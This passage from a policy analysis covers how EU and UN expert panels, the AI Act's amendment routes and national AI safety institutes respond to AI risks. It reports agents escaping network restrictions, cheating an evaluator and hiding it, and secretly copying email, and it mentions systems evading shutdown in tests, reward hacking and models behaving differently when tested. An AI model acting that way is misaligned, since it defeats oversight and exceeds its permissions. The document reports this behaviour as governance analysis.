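- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Most of this follows the Commission's list of systemic risks, which AP reported in July covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. "Socio-technical risks" is the least precise item, and could most easily include harms that come from how people and institutions use AI. Panel member Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies how information spreads online, addressed such harms in Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*, arguing that before people delegate tasks to AI systems, somebody has to define and measure how reliable the systems are for that task. The panel has not yet published anything on the subject.

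### Has the panel sent an alert?

The panel has probably not issued an alert. The Commission mentions none on its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, or in its account of the 23 November meeting. Uuk's newsletter, which follows the Act closely, doesn't report one either. This isn't conclusive, because an alert can stay secret, but other evidence also suggests there hasn't been one. In late November the members were still working out the scope of their first projects. The AI Office would also have had to inform the AI Board before acting on an alert, and Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting doesn't mention one.

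The public record of the panel's meetings is thin. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts*, a response to the draft of the 2025 regulation, asked for the agendas and minutes of the panel's hearings with outsiders to be published within two weeks. The Commission has so far put out short news items about the panel's ordinary meetings, and the one on 23 November gives the topics but no conclusions. An outsider can't tell whether any member proposed an alert or how the others reacted.

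### What an alert could have added

An alert about the July break-in would have given the Commission little new information, because OpenAI had informed it that month and the story was widely reported. The AI Office sent its first requests less than four weeks after the Commission's powers began in August, and an alert would have obliged it only to consider such measures. At most, an alert might have pressed the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. The panel could still argue for this if the companies' answers are poor.

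An alert in June about the escape that OpenAI's staff had seen in late May would have been more useful. The AI Office could at least have asked the company about it, though it couldn't yet compel an answer. But the panel had only just been formed and had no way of knowing what had happened inside OpenAI.

The same difficulty will arise in most cases where an alert would matter, because the panel has to know something the Commission doesn't but gets most of its inside information through the Commission. Members who work for evaluators may see problems early but may have promised the developer to keep them confidential.

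Members' own research and tests are most useful for companies that the Commission hasn't been watching. Only about ten developers received the security questions in August, so the Commission might well learn something new from an alert about a smaller company's model that matches the leading ones.

On 23 November the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for the panel's future work, and it will discuss the suggestions with them. A member with a concern like this can raise it without first finding 30 colleagues to vote for an alert, though this easier route still depends on the AI Office taking an interest.

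## Can a finding by EU experts change the rules themselves?

A qualified alert concerns one model, and the rules change by four other routes. The Commission or its AI Office starts all four, and the Act doesn't require it to consult the scientific panel on any of them.

| What changes | Who starts it | The AI Board's role | Who can block it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | The Commission, by delegated act | The Commission must consider its views in the yearly review | Parliament or the Council | Up to three months after the Commission adopts the act, or six with an extension |
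| The compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria | The Commission, by delegated act | It may give an opinion | Parliament or the Council | The same |
| The code of practice for general-purpose AI | The AI Office | It monitors the code together with the AI Office | Nobody, but companies can refuse to sign | No fixed period |
| Banned practices, the areas of Annex III and anything else in the Act | The Commission, by proposing a new law | The Commission must consider its views in its reviews | Parliament or the Council | 250 days for the 2026 amendments |

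The table follows the Act as legislators adopted it in 2024. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* highlights later deadlines, lighter duties for some businesses and new bans in the 2026 amendments. None of those changes alters these routes.

### The first yearly review

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission adopted its first yearly assessment of Annex III and the banned practices on 20 May 2026, in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). By then the evidence was at least ten months old. The AI Office had questioned member states through subgroups of the AI Board in May and June 2025, run a public consultation that closed on 18 July, and studied AI incidents up to the end of May.

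Most of the member states present saw no need to change the bans, and many said the same about Annex III. They argued it was too early, because the duties for high-risk systems didn't yet apply and the Commission hadn't finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. That is a fair reason for caution, but the same argument would have applied to almost any expert finding at that stage, however good the evidence.

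The consultation drew 547 responses. Companies sent 150, universities and research institutes sent 18, and 28 academics answered as individuals. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% proposed additions to Annex III. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the lists, so these low percentages are weak evidence that the lists were adequate.

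For incidents, the Commission relied mainly on a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The database uses AI to collect cases from public sources, mostly the news, and held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission judged that almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. It excluded purely hypothetical incidents and examined about 1,100, or 30% of the total, in detail.

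The clearest result concerned sexual deepfakes of real people and child sexual abuse material. The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people didn't cover systems that make such images, because the systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. The Commission called this a potential gap. It left other concerns for monitoring, including AI companions, mental health chatbots, AI-assisted scams, political disinformation, and emotion recognition in migration control.

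The scientific panel couldn't have contributed to the report, since the Commission adopted it twelve days before appointing the panel. For the next assessment, due in 2026, the Commission planned to gather data with the AI Board and national authorities, and didn't mention the panel. The panel could still send in its views, because Article 112 obliges the Commission to take account of the findings of the Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources".

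Reviews of other parts of the Act come much later. The European Commission says it must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether the supervision system needs strengthening. A review of the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. If a review shows that the Act needs changing, the Commission must propose amendments, but it also decides whether they are necessary.

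### What the Commission can change by itself

Under Article 7, the Commission can add, modify or delete uses in Annex III by delegated act. It can't add new areas this way, so a new use must belong to one of the eight existing ones. The use must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission says in its report that novelty or public concern is not enough. To delete a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that deleting it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

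The same kind of measure can change the compute threshold (Article 51) and the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model below it (Article 52). The panel is most likely to influence the rules here, because Article 68 tasks it with advising the AI Office on which models count as having systemic risk. Under a recital, the AI Office should also engage with scientists, industry and civil society when the threshold needs adjusting, but the Commission can still change the threshold without asking the panel.

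Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts, but the member states designate them. It then notifies Parliament and the Council, either of which can object within three months under Article 97 or extend that period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament, including absentees, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Delegated acts are therefore hard to block, and those the Commission wants will usually pass. If the Commission doesn't want one, neither the panel nor the AI Board can make it draft one.

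### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is easier to update because it isn't law. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other interested groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

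Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating revisions to the codes of practice, but sets no date for them. Nobody can formally veto a revision, but a company that dislikes a new version can decline to sign it and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A much more demanding version could therefore lose signatories.

For experts, the code has a clear advantage over the other routes. Specialists wrote it, and large companies agreed to follow it, a year before the scientific panel existed. The panel could suggest changes to the AI Office at any time, and if the office agreed, it could start a revision without a vote in Parliament or the Council. But the code can only spell out duties that the Act already places on model providers.

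### How the 2026 amendments became law

Any other change requires a new law, which only the Commission can propose and which Parliament and the Council must both approve. The 2026 amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, were the first formal change to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The Commission said it proposed this because companies would have to meet the high-risk duties before the technical standards explaining how to meet them were ready. LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025) reports that Virkkunen told ministers in June 2025 that the EU shouldn't rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards and guidelines were late. It adds that the technology industry was already demanding that the EU "stop the clock" on the Act's deadlines. StartupCafe's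 *UE va continua implementarea regulilor privind inteligența artificială* (2025) reports that in July the Commission publicly refused a pause requested by Meta, Alphabet, Mistral and others. The Commission also said then that it would propose simpler digital rules towards the end of the year.

The proposal came on 19 November 2025. According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Virkkunen told reporters that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". The same article mentions reports of lobbying by large American and European technology companies and of concerns in Washington. Late preparations and lobbying probably both contributed to the delay. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still unfinished in May 2026, and companies had been asking for a delay.

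Neither explanation involves a warning from an expert body. The scientific panel didn't exist when the Commission made its proposal, and ministers approved the final text four weeks after the panel's appointment. On 10 November 2025, nine days before the proposal, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published a letter in which 73 scientists asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning by the following year. Their request wasn't about the Omnibus, but according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), they said that the claim relied on technology executives' marketing and that such hype could lead to harmful policy changes.

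The new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material filled the gap that the Commission had found in its yearly review, but the review probably didn't cause the change. The Commission sent its report to Parliament and the Council less than six weeks before ministers gave their final approval on 29 June. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), observers had expected a deal in late April, but negotiators were still disagreeing about Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws. The Commission may have shared its evidence earlier, but it sent the formal report after negotiations had begun.

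The regulation is dated 8 July (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), and the EU published it on 24 July (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). It came into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply. That deadline gave lawmakers a reason to hurry. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and a proposal based on an expert warning would lack that pressure unless the warning concerned something already in the news.

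### A case that falls between the routes

Suppose researchers show that benefits offices, licensing authorities and social housing agencies in several member states have come to depend on AI recommendations. Officials still sign every decision, but they no longer check the reasons. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the small American nonprofit DG Humana, gives an invented example. A clerk in a housing office gets a ranked list of 200 applicants each morning and has 40 minutes to review it, or 12 seconds per person. Her employer describes her right to move any name on the list as the safeguard.

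The people affected in this case have lost something, because the official who is supposed to consider their circumstances doesn't really do so. Nobody has broken into anything, though, and the software may be working as its makers intended.

An alert would be a poor fit. If all the offices used tools built on the same general-purpose model, the panel could perhaps describe an EU-level risk and name the model's provider. But the Commission's powers would then apply to the provider, while the problem lies in how the offices work. If the tools came from a dozen vendors using different models, the panel would have no single provider to name.

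The Commission could also amend the designation criteria in Annex XIII so that heavy use by public authorities counted towards treating a model as having systemic risk, but this would bind only the provider. The provider would have to assess more risks, while officials could go on approving the model's advice without checking it. The code of practice could ask providers to study how often users do this, which would at least produce evidence, but it wouldn't bind the authorities either.

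Annex III covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page uses a public benefit application as an example of why the EU needs the law, since people often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision. Several respondents to the 2025 consultation complained that the annex doesn't explicitly mention social welfare or social housing, and the Commission said it would monitor the area. Coverage of licences is more doubtful. One member state suggested adding AI that helps authorities decide on driving licences, firearms licences and permits to work with explosives, but the Commission found "scant evidence" that these uses were risky enough. Tools that help a city choose which roads to repair might not belong to any of the annex's eight areas, and covering them could require a new area, which means new legislation.

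For the high-risk tools the annex does cover, Article 14 of the Act already requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. But the Omnibus postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. It also isn't clear how much difference these duties will make in an office like the one in the example, where a clerk could be fully aware of the tendency and still have only 12 seconds per name.

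Article 7 rests on a similar assumption. One factor the Commission considers when judging a new use is whether a human can override the system. In this case officials can override every recommendation, which might count in the system's favour, but they never do.

A ban would be even harder to justify. The Commission considers a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and other EU laws don't deal with it adequately. Data protection law already restricts solely automated decisions, and the authorities would point out that an official signs each decision. Banning AI recommendations in public offices would also stop the uses that work well.

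The evidence might not reach the Commission in a form it can use. Its review relied on incidents, and an unchecked recommendation becomes an incident only when someone suffers a visible harm and a journalist reports it. The review did include one such case, in which an algorithm flagged people receiving housing benefit as possible fraudsters, leading to unnecessary investigations. In the hypothetical case, though, most recommendations might be right, and the researchers' finding would be about how officials behave across thousands of ordinary decisions.

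The Commission could still propose a new law. It might, for example, require public authorities to have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation, and to publish how often the officials and the AI disagree. This would address the problem directly, but it would burden the offices of the same governments that have to approve it in the Council. Those governments could also argue that how a country runs its administration is mostly its own business.

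The Commission assesses one use, one practice or one model at a time. It might reasonably conclude that each tool in this case poses a modest risk. But the loss comes from the number of decisions that officials have handed over, and no article requires the Commission to add those up.

### Is the Act enough?

On 16 November 2026, two bodies that advise the Commission published a joint statement: its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. According to DG Humana, the Commission's news page described this as an unusual step. The ethics group can give advice on its own initiative. According to the abstract in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They want the EU to avoid weakening its existing laws, enforce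 the AI Act effectively, and keep regulation up to date with the technology.

The advisers would let low-risk applications move faster, but they want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and to learn from near misses as well as failures. The point about reversibility applies to the public offices in the hypothetical case, because an authority that has stopped training people to make these decisions can't easily go back to making them without AI.

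The advisers also want to safeguard "human agency", meaning people's ability to act and decide for themselves. In its commentary, DG Humana asks whose agency would be protected, since the person using a system, the person overseeing it and the person it affects can have different interests. In the housing office example, giving the clerk a better explanation of the ranking would help her but wouldn't give an applicant any way to challenge it.

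Virkkunen had sounded more confident in October. Foo reports in *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est « bien armée »* that she told Reuters Europe was well prepared and the Act covered the whole life cycle of advanced models. She rejected some companies' complaints that the rules were already out of date, arguing that legislators had anticipated later developments by requiring risk assessments, the use of outside experts and continued monitoring of models. She also said regulators would take the scientific panel's recommendations into account.

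Virkkunen and the advisers both want to keep the Act and enforce it, but they disagree about whether the existing law, properly enforced, will be enough for future developments. Virkkunen was answering questions about the loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and defending the Act against companies that wanted it scaled back.

The best evidence for Virkkunen's view is that the Commission could question both companies within weeks of the summer's incidents, using powers that legislators had written two years earlier. That suggests the Act is reasonably flexible about dangerous models. Her claim is weaker for the rest of the Act. In May the Commission found a gap in the list of banned practices, and legislators amended that list less than three months before the interview. The safeguards she named also apply mainly to companies that develop models, and would do little about officials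 who have stopped checking recommendations.

Before a November meeting of EU leaders on AI, Finland and Estonia called for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which describes their letter, also reports that Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that on 1 December ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety. The EU could do much of this through funding and coordination, without amending the Act.

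The Commission was also getting advice to loosen its rules. At the end of November its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, published a plan warning that Europe could fall further behind in the global AI race. Infostart's *EU* (2026) reports that he listed simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted funding as ways to speed up progress. Like the joint statement, he said that AI must leave people in charge of decisions. Neither document binds the Commission, which could cite either one when it next decides whether to propose amending the Act.

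## What can the UN scientific panel on AI do beyond publishing reports?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can choose its own subjects, publish quickly and discuss its findings with governments. Unlike the EU's experts, it cannot send an alert to an office that has legal powers over companies, so any change to the rules depends on what those governments then do.

### What the mandate allows

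The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the idea came from an advisory body set up by the Secretary-General. That body spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a common scientific basis. The panel's 40 members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

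The panel's main task is an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can describe what a rule would probably achieve but can't tell governments to adopt it. They can also publish thematic briefs between reports, and under the resolution the co-chairs discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel assesses existing research and, unlike the European Commission, can't require a company to hand over documents or give access to a model.

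Members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) adds that UN staff support the work without directing it, and that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. That makes the panel more independent than its EU counterpart, which relies on the AI Office for half of its secretariat. But the UN panel may include people from the private sector, whereas the EU excludes anyone who works for an AI provider.

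The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI. The members apply this strictly and also leave out the military side of chemical and biological misuse. The panel could therefore study automated policing but not automated armies, which excludes the part of the gradual disempowerment argument that concerns soldiers.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments discuss the subject and receive the panel's annual reports. Its first meeting was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. Governments receive the findings at a scheduled meeting, but they don't have to respond to them there.

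The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN had no business dictating how countries govern AI. Two Americans sit on the panel anyway, because its members don't represent governments. The objection matters mostly because American companies develop many of the leading models, so the government best placed to act on the panel's findings doesn't think the UN should have a role.

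### What the July report found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office, and the report shows signs of haste. In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while its economy chapter gives the year as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States.

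The panel concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act by themselves) will follow instructions. Testing doesn't provide that guarantee either, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Developers also design most of the safety tests and mostly choose which results governments see, so assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill".

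The panel was also sceptical about human oversight, which nobody has yet turned into a measurable requirement. It found that adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically improve the outcome, and suggested using people for cases that are uncertain, depend heavily on context or raise ethical questions. On this view, the clerk in the housing office example would do better to spend her 40 minutes on the 20 most doubtful cases, giving each two minutes instead of 12 seconds, but she would need a reliable way to find them.

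The panel couldn't have known that OpenAI's agents had been getting around network restrictions since May, because the company hadn't yet disclosed it. The panel's summary instead described laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A body that assesses published evidence learns of incidents like OpenAI's only after companies disclose them.

The panel reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total. Decisions about training data, safeguards and release therefore rest largely with a few companies. The panel warned that this concentration of power "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

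The panel also warned that countries that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. It cites one full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. Other forecasts it cites are far smaller, with AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, the panel doesn't conclude that citizens would also lose bargaining power over the state.

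Human autonomy gets less attention. The chapter with "autonomy" in its title mostly covers neglected languages, risks to children and AI companions. Some of the most useful evidence on dependence is in the education chapter, which describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but worse in a later test. A version that gave guided hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm. The experiment shows that people can lose skills while appearing to gain them, at least in a classroom, and that the chatbot's design affects how much they lose.

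The panel lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, and two of them bear on whether its findings could lead to new rules. It has found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but little evidence of how well any of them work, so a lawmaker who accepted its warnings wouldn't learn from it which rule to adopt. It also doesn't know how individual people's interactions with AI add up to effects on society, such as changes in civic participation. The existing evidence consists of what the panel calls "snapshots", which don't show how these effects build up over time, and gradual disempowerment is a claim about that buildup.

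### The first thematic brief

The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, 62 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the July break-in and 26 days after the company's technical report. The European Commission's first yearly review under the AI Act was much slower. The panel could work quickly because others had already investigated. It used both companies' disclosures, METR's analysis and wider research, and published the text as an "advance unedited version".

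According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and their activity extended to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to dpa-AFX's report on the brief, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

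In passages that Common Dreams quotes, the panel distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. An AI system usually gives fewer wrong answers due to lack of knowledge as it becomes more competent. But a system that consistently works towards a goal its user doesn't want may get worse, because better planning helps it reach that goal. The panel classifies the July incident as misalignment. If it is right, developers can't count on more capable models to solve the problem.

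The brief also explains how such goals can arise when developers train a model by rewarding high scores. The model may learn to score well without doing the intended task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

The panel's press release gives two explanations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more serious concern is that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The evidence for the default interpretation is stronger, since the investigations documented failures of network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The claim about training depends more on interpretations of the agents' messages and on research about other systems.

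The panel didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It noted that some experts find outcomes such as human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others dismiss them. It didn't treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief comes closest to discussing gradual disempowerment in its passage on marginalisation, but that passage concerns where a loss of control might lead rather than a slow change in institutions.

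The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and makes no recommendations. Its one observation that supports international action is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

Many readers will have taken the brief as a recommendation anyway. The UN's own news service reported it under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), and panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The mandate restricts what the panel writes, but has less effect on how its members and the press interpret it.

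### What followed the brief

UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a statement supporting the brief on the day it came out. He encouraged experts from leading AI companies and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel's work. The statement is the clearest effect of the brief because it was about the brief, but it did not commit any government to anything.

On the same day, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Finland's president and Norway's prime minister initiated it, according to dpa-AFX. Guterres noted a call for states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The brief probably did not cause the declaration, because governments normally agree on such a text before the day they adopt it. Both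 documents responded to events of the same summer.

An institution of this kind would give the panel a body that has to act on a finding, which it currently lacks. If the institution had to convene governments whenever experts determined that a model had crossed a threshold, the arrangement would be a trigger, though the governments could still meet and do nothing. So far the 22 signatories, about a ninth of the UN's members, have proposed only to explore the idea.

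The Security Council discussed AI and international security two days later, on 23 September, with Yoshua Bengio in attendance. The brief did not prompt this meeting either. Hindustan Times reported when the brief came out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already due to speak to the Council that week. If anything, the week's meetings influenced the brief, because the panel said it was publishing an unedited version as world leaders gathered in New York.

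Several American authorities have opened investigations into the incident itself, though these might look like a response to the panel. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general, as well as separate inquiries in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The Senate inquiry and the European Commission's first requests for information both began before the panel's brief appeared.

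The brief has had some influence on how people talk about such events. In late November, Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* still used the panel's definition of loss of control when reporting on later incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. A shared definition would be useful if governments ever negotiate a rule. Press coverage of the brief up to then mentions no binding decision based on it. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, which the panel had not recommended.

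### How the International AI Safety Report differs

Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which is older than the UN panel. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Because a yearly report goes out of date quickly, the team also published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, much as the UN panel now publishes thematic briefs.

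The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel differ in subject and authority. The report covers general-purpose AI, mainly its capabilities, its risks and how to manage them. More than 100 experts contribute, advised by nominees of some 30 countries and several international organisations. The UN panel covers the benefits and risks of all non-military AI, including its use in farming and schools and its poor performance in some languages. The panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, to which nearly every country belongs, while the report depends on the governments that choose to support it. Neither can oblige a government to respond.

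In February 2026, Bengio presented the second edition to ministers and officials. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), he identified a growing risk from agents that work for long periods, obtain credentials, access the internet and interact with one another. OpenAI's agents did all of these things within a few months. Experts had publicly given officials a fairly specific warning about this type of incident, and it didn't prevent one.

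The UN panel's preliminary report relied on the *International AI Safety Report* for several central claims, including the evidence dilemma, the dependence on developers' goodwill and the inadequacy of current governance. This was sensible for a panel with less than five months to write, and because the two bodies share a chair, they are less likely to contradict each other. But when both report the same thing, governments shouldn't count it as two independent findings.

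### Criticisms of the panel

Some critics think the panel presents political choices as science. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel's brief treats a failure of security and management as a mystery about AI models. They say OpenAI's system worked as built. The company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which needs no theory about future catastrophes. Dignum served on the advisory body that first proposed the panel, so their criticism doesn't come from hostility to the UN.

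The panel anticipated part of this. It explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It also discussed liability, but found it hard to say who caused a harm, what reasonable care means for advanced AI, and who would pay for losses too large for one firm. Those problems are real, and liability normally applies after someone has suffered a loss.

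Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive about the panel's wording. The panel wrote that some agents "willingly" accepted getting no reward for the good of the group, which attributes a motive to them based on text they produced. But the critics also go beyond their evidence when they treat such text as nothing but plausible output. Whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour is an open research question, and the panel treated it as one in its July report. The answer hardly matters to a regulator deciding whether OpenAI's network controls were adequate.

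The choice of subject was a political decision too. In July the panel had named possible topics for its briefs, including child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work, but it started with the Hugging Face incident. A brief on which instruments work would have filled a gap that the panel itself had identified, and might have been more directly useful to lawmakers, though the panel can reasonably reply that briefs are meant for new events and that this one was serious. If dramatic incidents keep taking priority, the panel will be slow to address harms that don't cause such incidents.

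The panel's July report also tests the limits of its "non-prescriptive" mandate. It states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. These are effectively recommendations, and a panel that the UN created isn't the most neutral judge of a UN platform. The report's defenders could answer that the mandate also requires it to be relevant to policy, and that facts with no hint of their implications would help nobody.

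The panel's reliance on consensus has also drawn complaints. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The report notes that no member is expected to endorse every point, but readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

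This caution can make the wording oddly vague. The report's passage on elections describes robocalls that used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" to discourage people from voting in a primary. These are almost certainly the calls that imitated President Biden in New Hampshire in 2024, but the report names neither him nor the country. Caution also has benefits, since a finding that experts from rival powers accept is harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda. It also didn't stop the panel from naming OpenAI in the title of its brief less than three months later.

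The panel's most serious weakness is that governments are legally free to ignore everything it publishes. Some treaties in other fields oblige governments to act on expert findings, but resolution 79/325 contains no such obligation. UN officials hope that publicity will help persuade governments to act. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in a UN press release that the report had put the effects of AI on inequality on the record and made them "impossible to set aside".

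The panel may have more influence in countries with few other sources of advice. Its July report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and notes that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up. For a ministry with no AI specialists, a free assessment by independent scientists could shape a national law. It would have less effect on the conduct of the leading developers, since almost all are in the United States and China.

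## What role do government AI safety institutes play?

Unlike the EU and UN panels, an AI safety institute has its own technical staff, who test models, often before release. These tests give a government evidence it couldn't get from published research. But in Britain and the United States, developers share unreleased models by agreement, and if a test finds a problem, the institute can only advise.

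### Legal footing and money

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI is a directorate of a government department and no statute establishes it, so ministers can move, rename or close it without asking Parliament.

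The US equivalent also dates from 2023 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The new name fits President Trump's announcement that official documents would call AI "super intelligence", as reported by Fladgate. The centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

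Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity. The institute mainly writes guidance on testing AI systems, and it too has no powers over developers.

These bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on international best practice. Two members, AISI and the US centre, jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

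### What companies let the institutes see

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The cooperation also includes a research agreement with Google DeepMind and attempts by one AISI team to defeat the internal monitors that leading companies use to catch misbehaving models.

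At the Bletchley Park summit, companies agreed to give governments early access to their models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee later found that the UK institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

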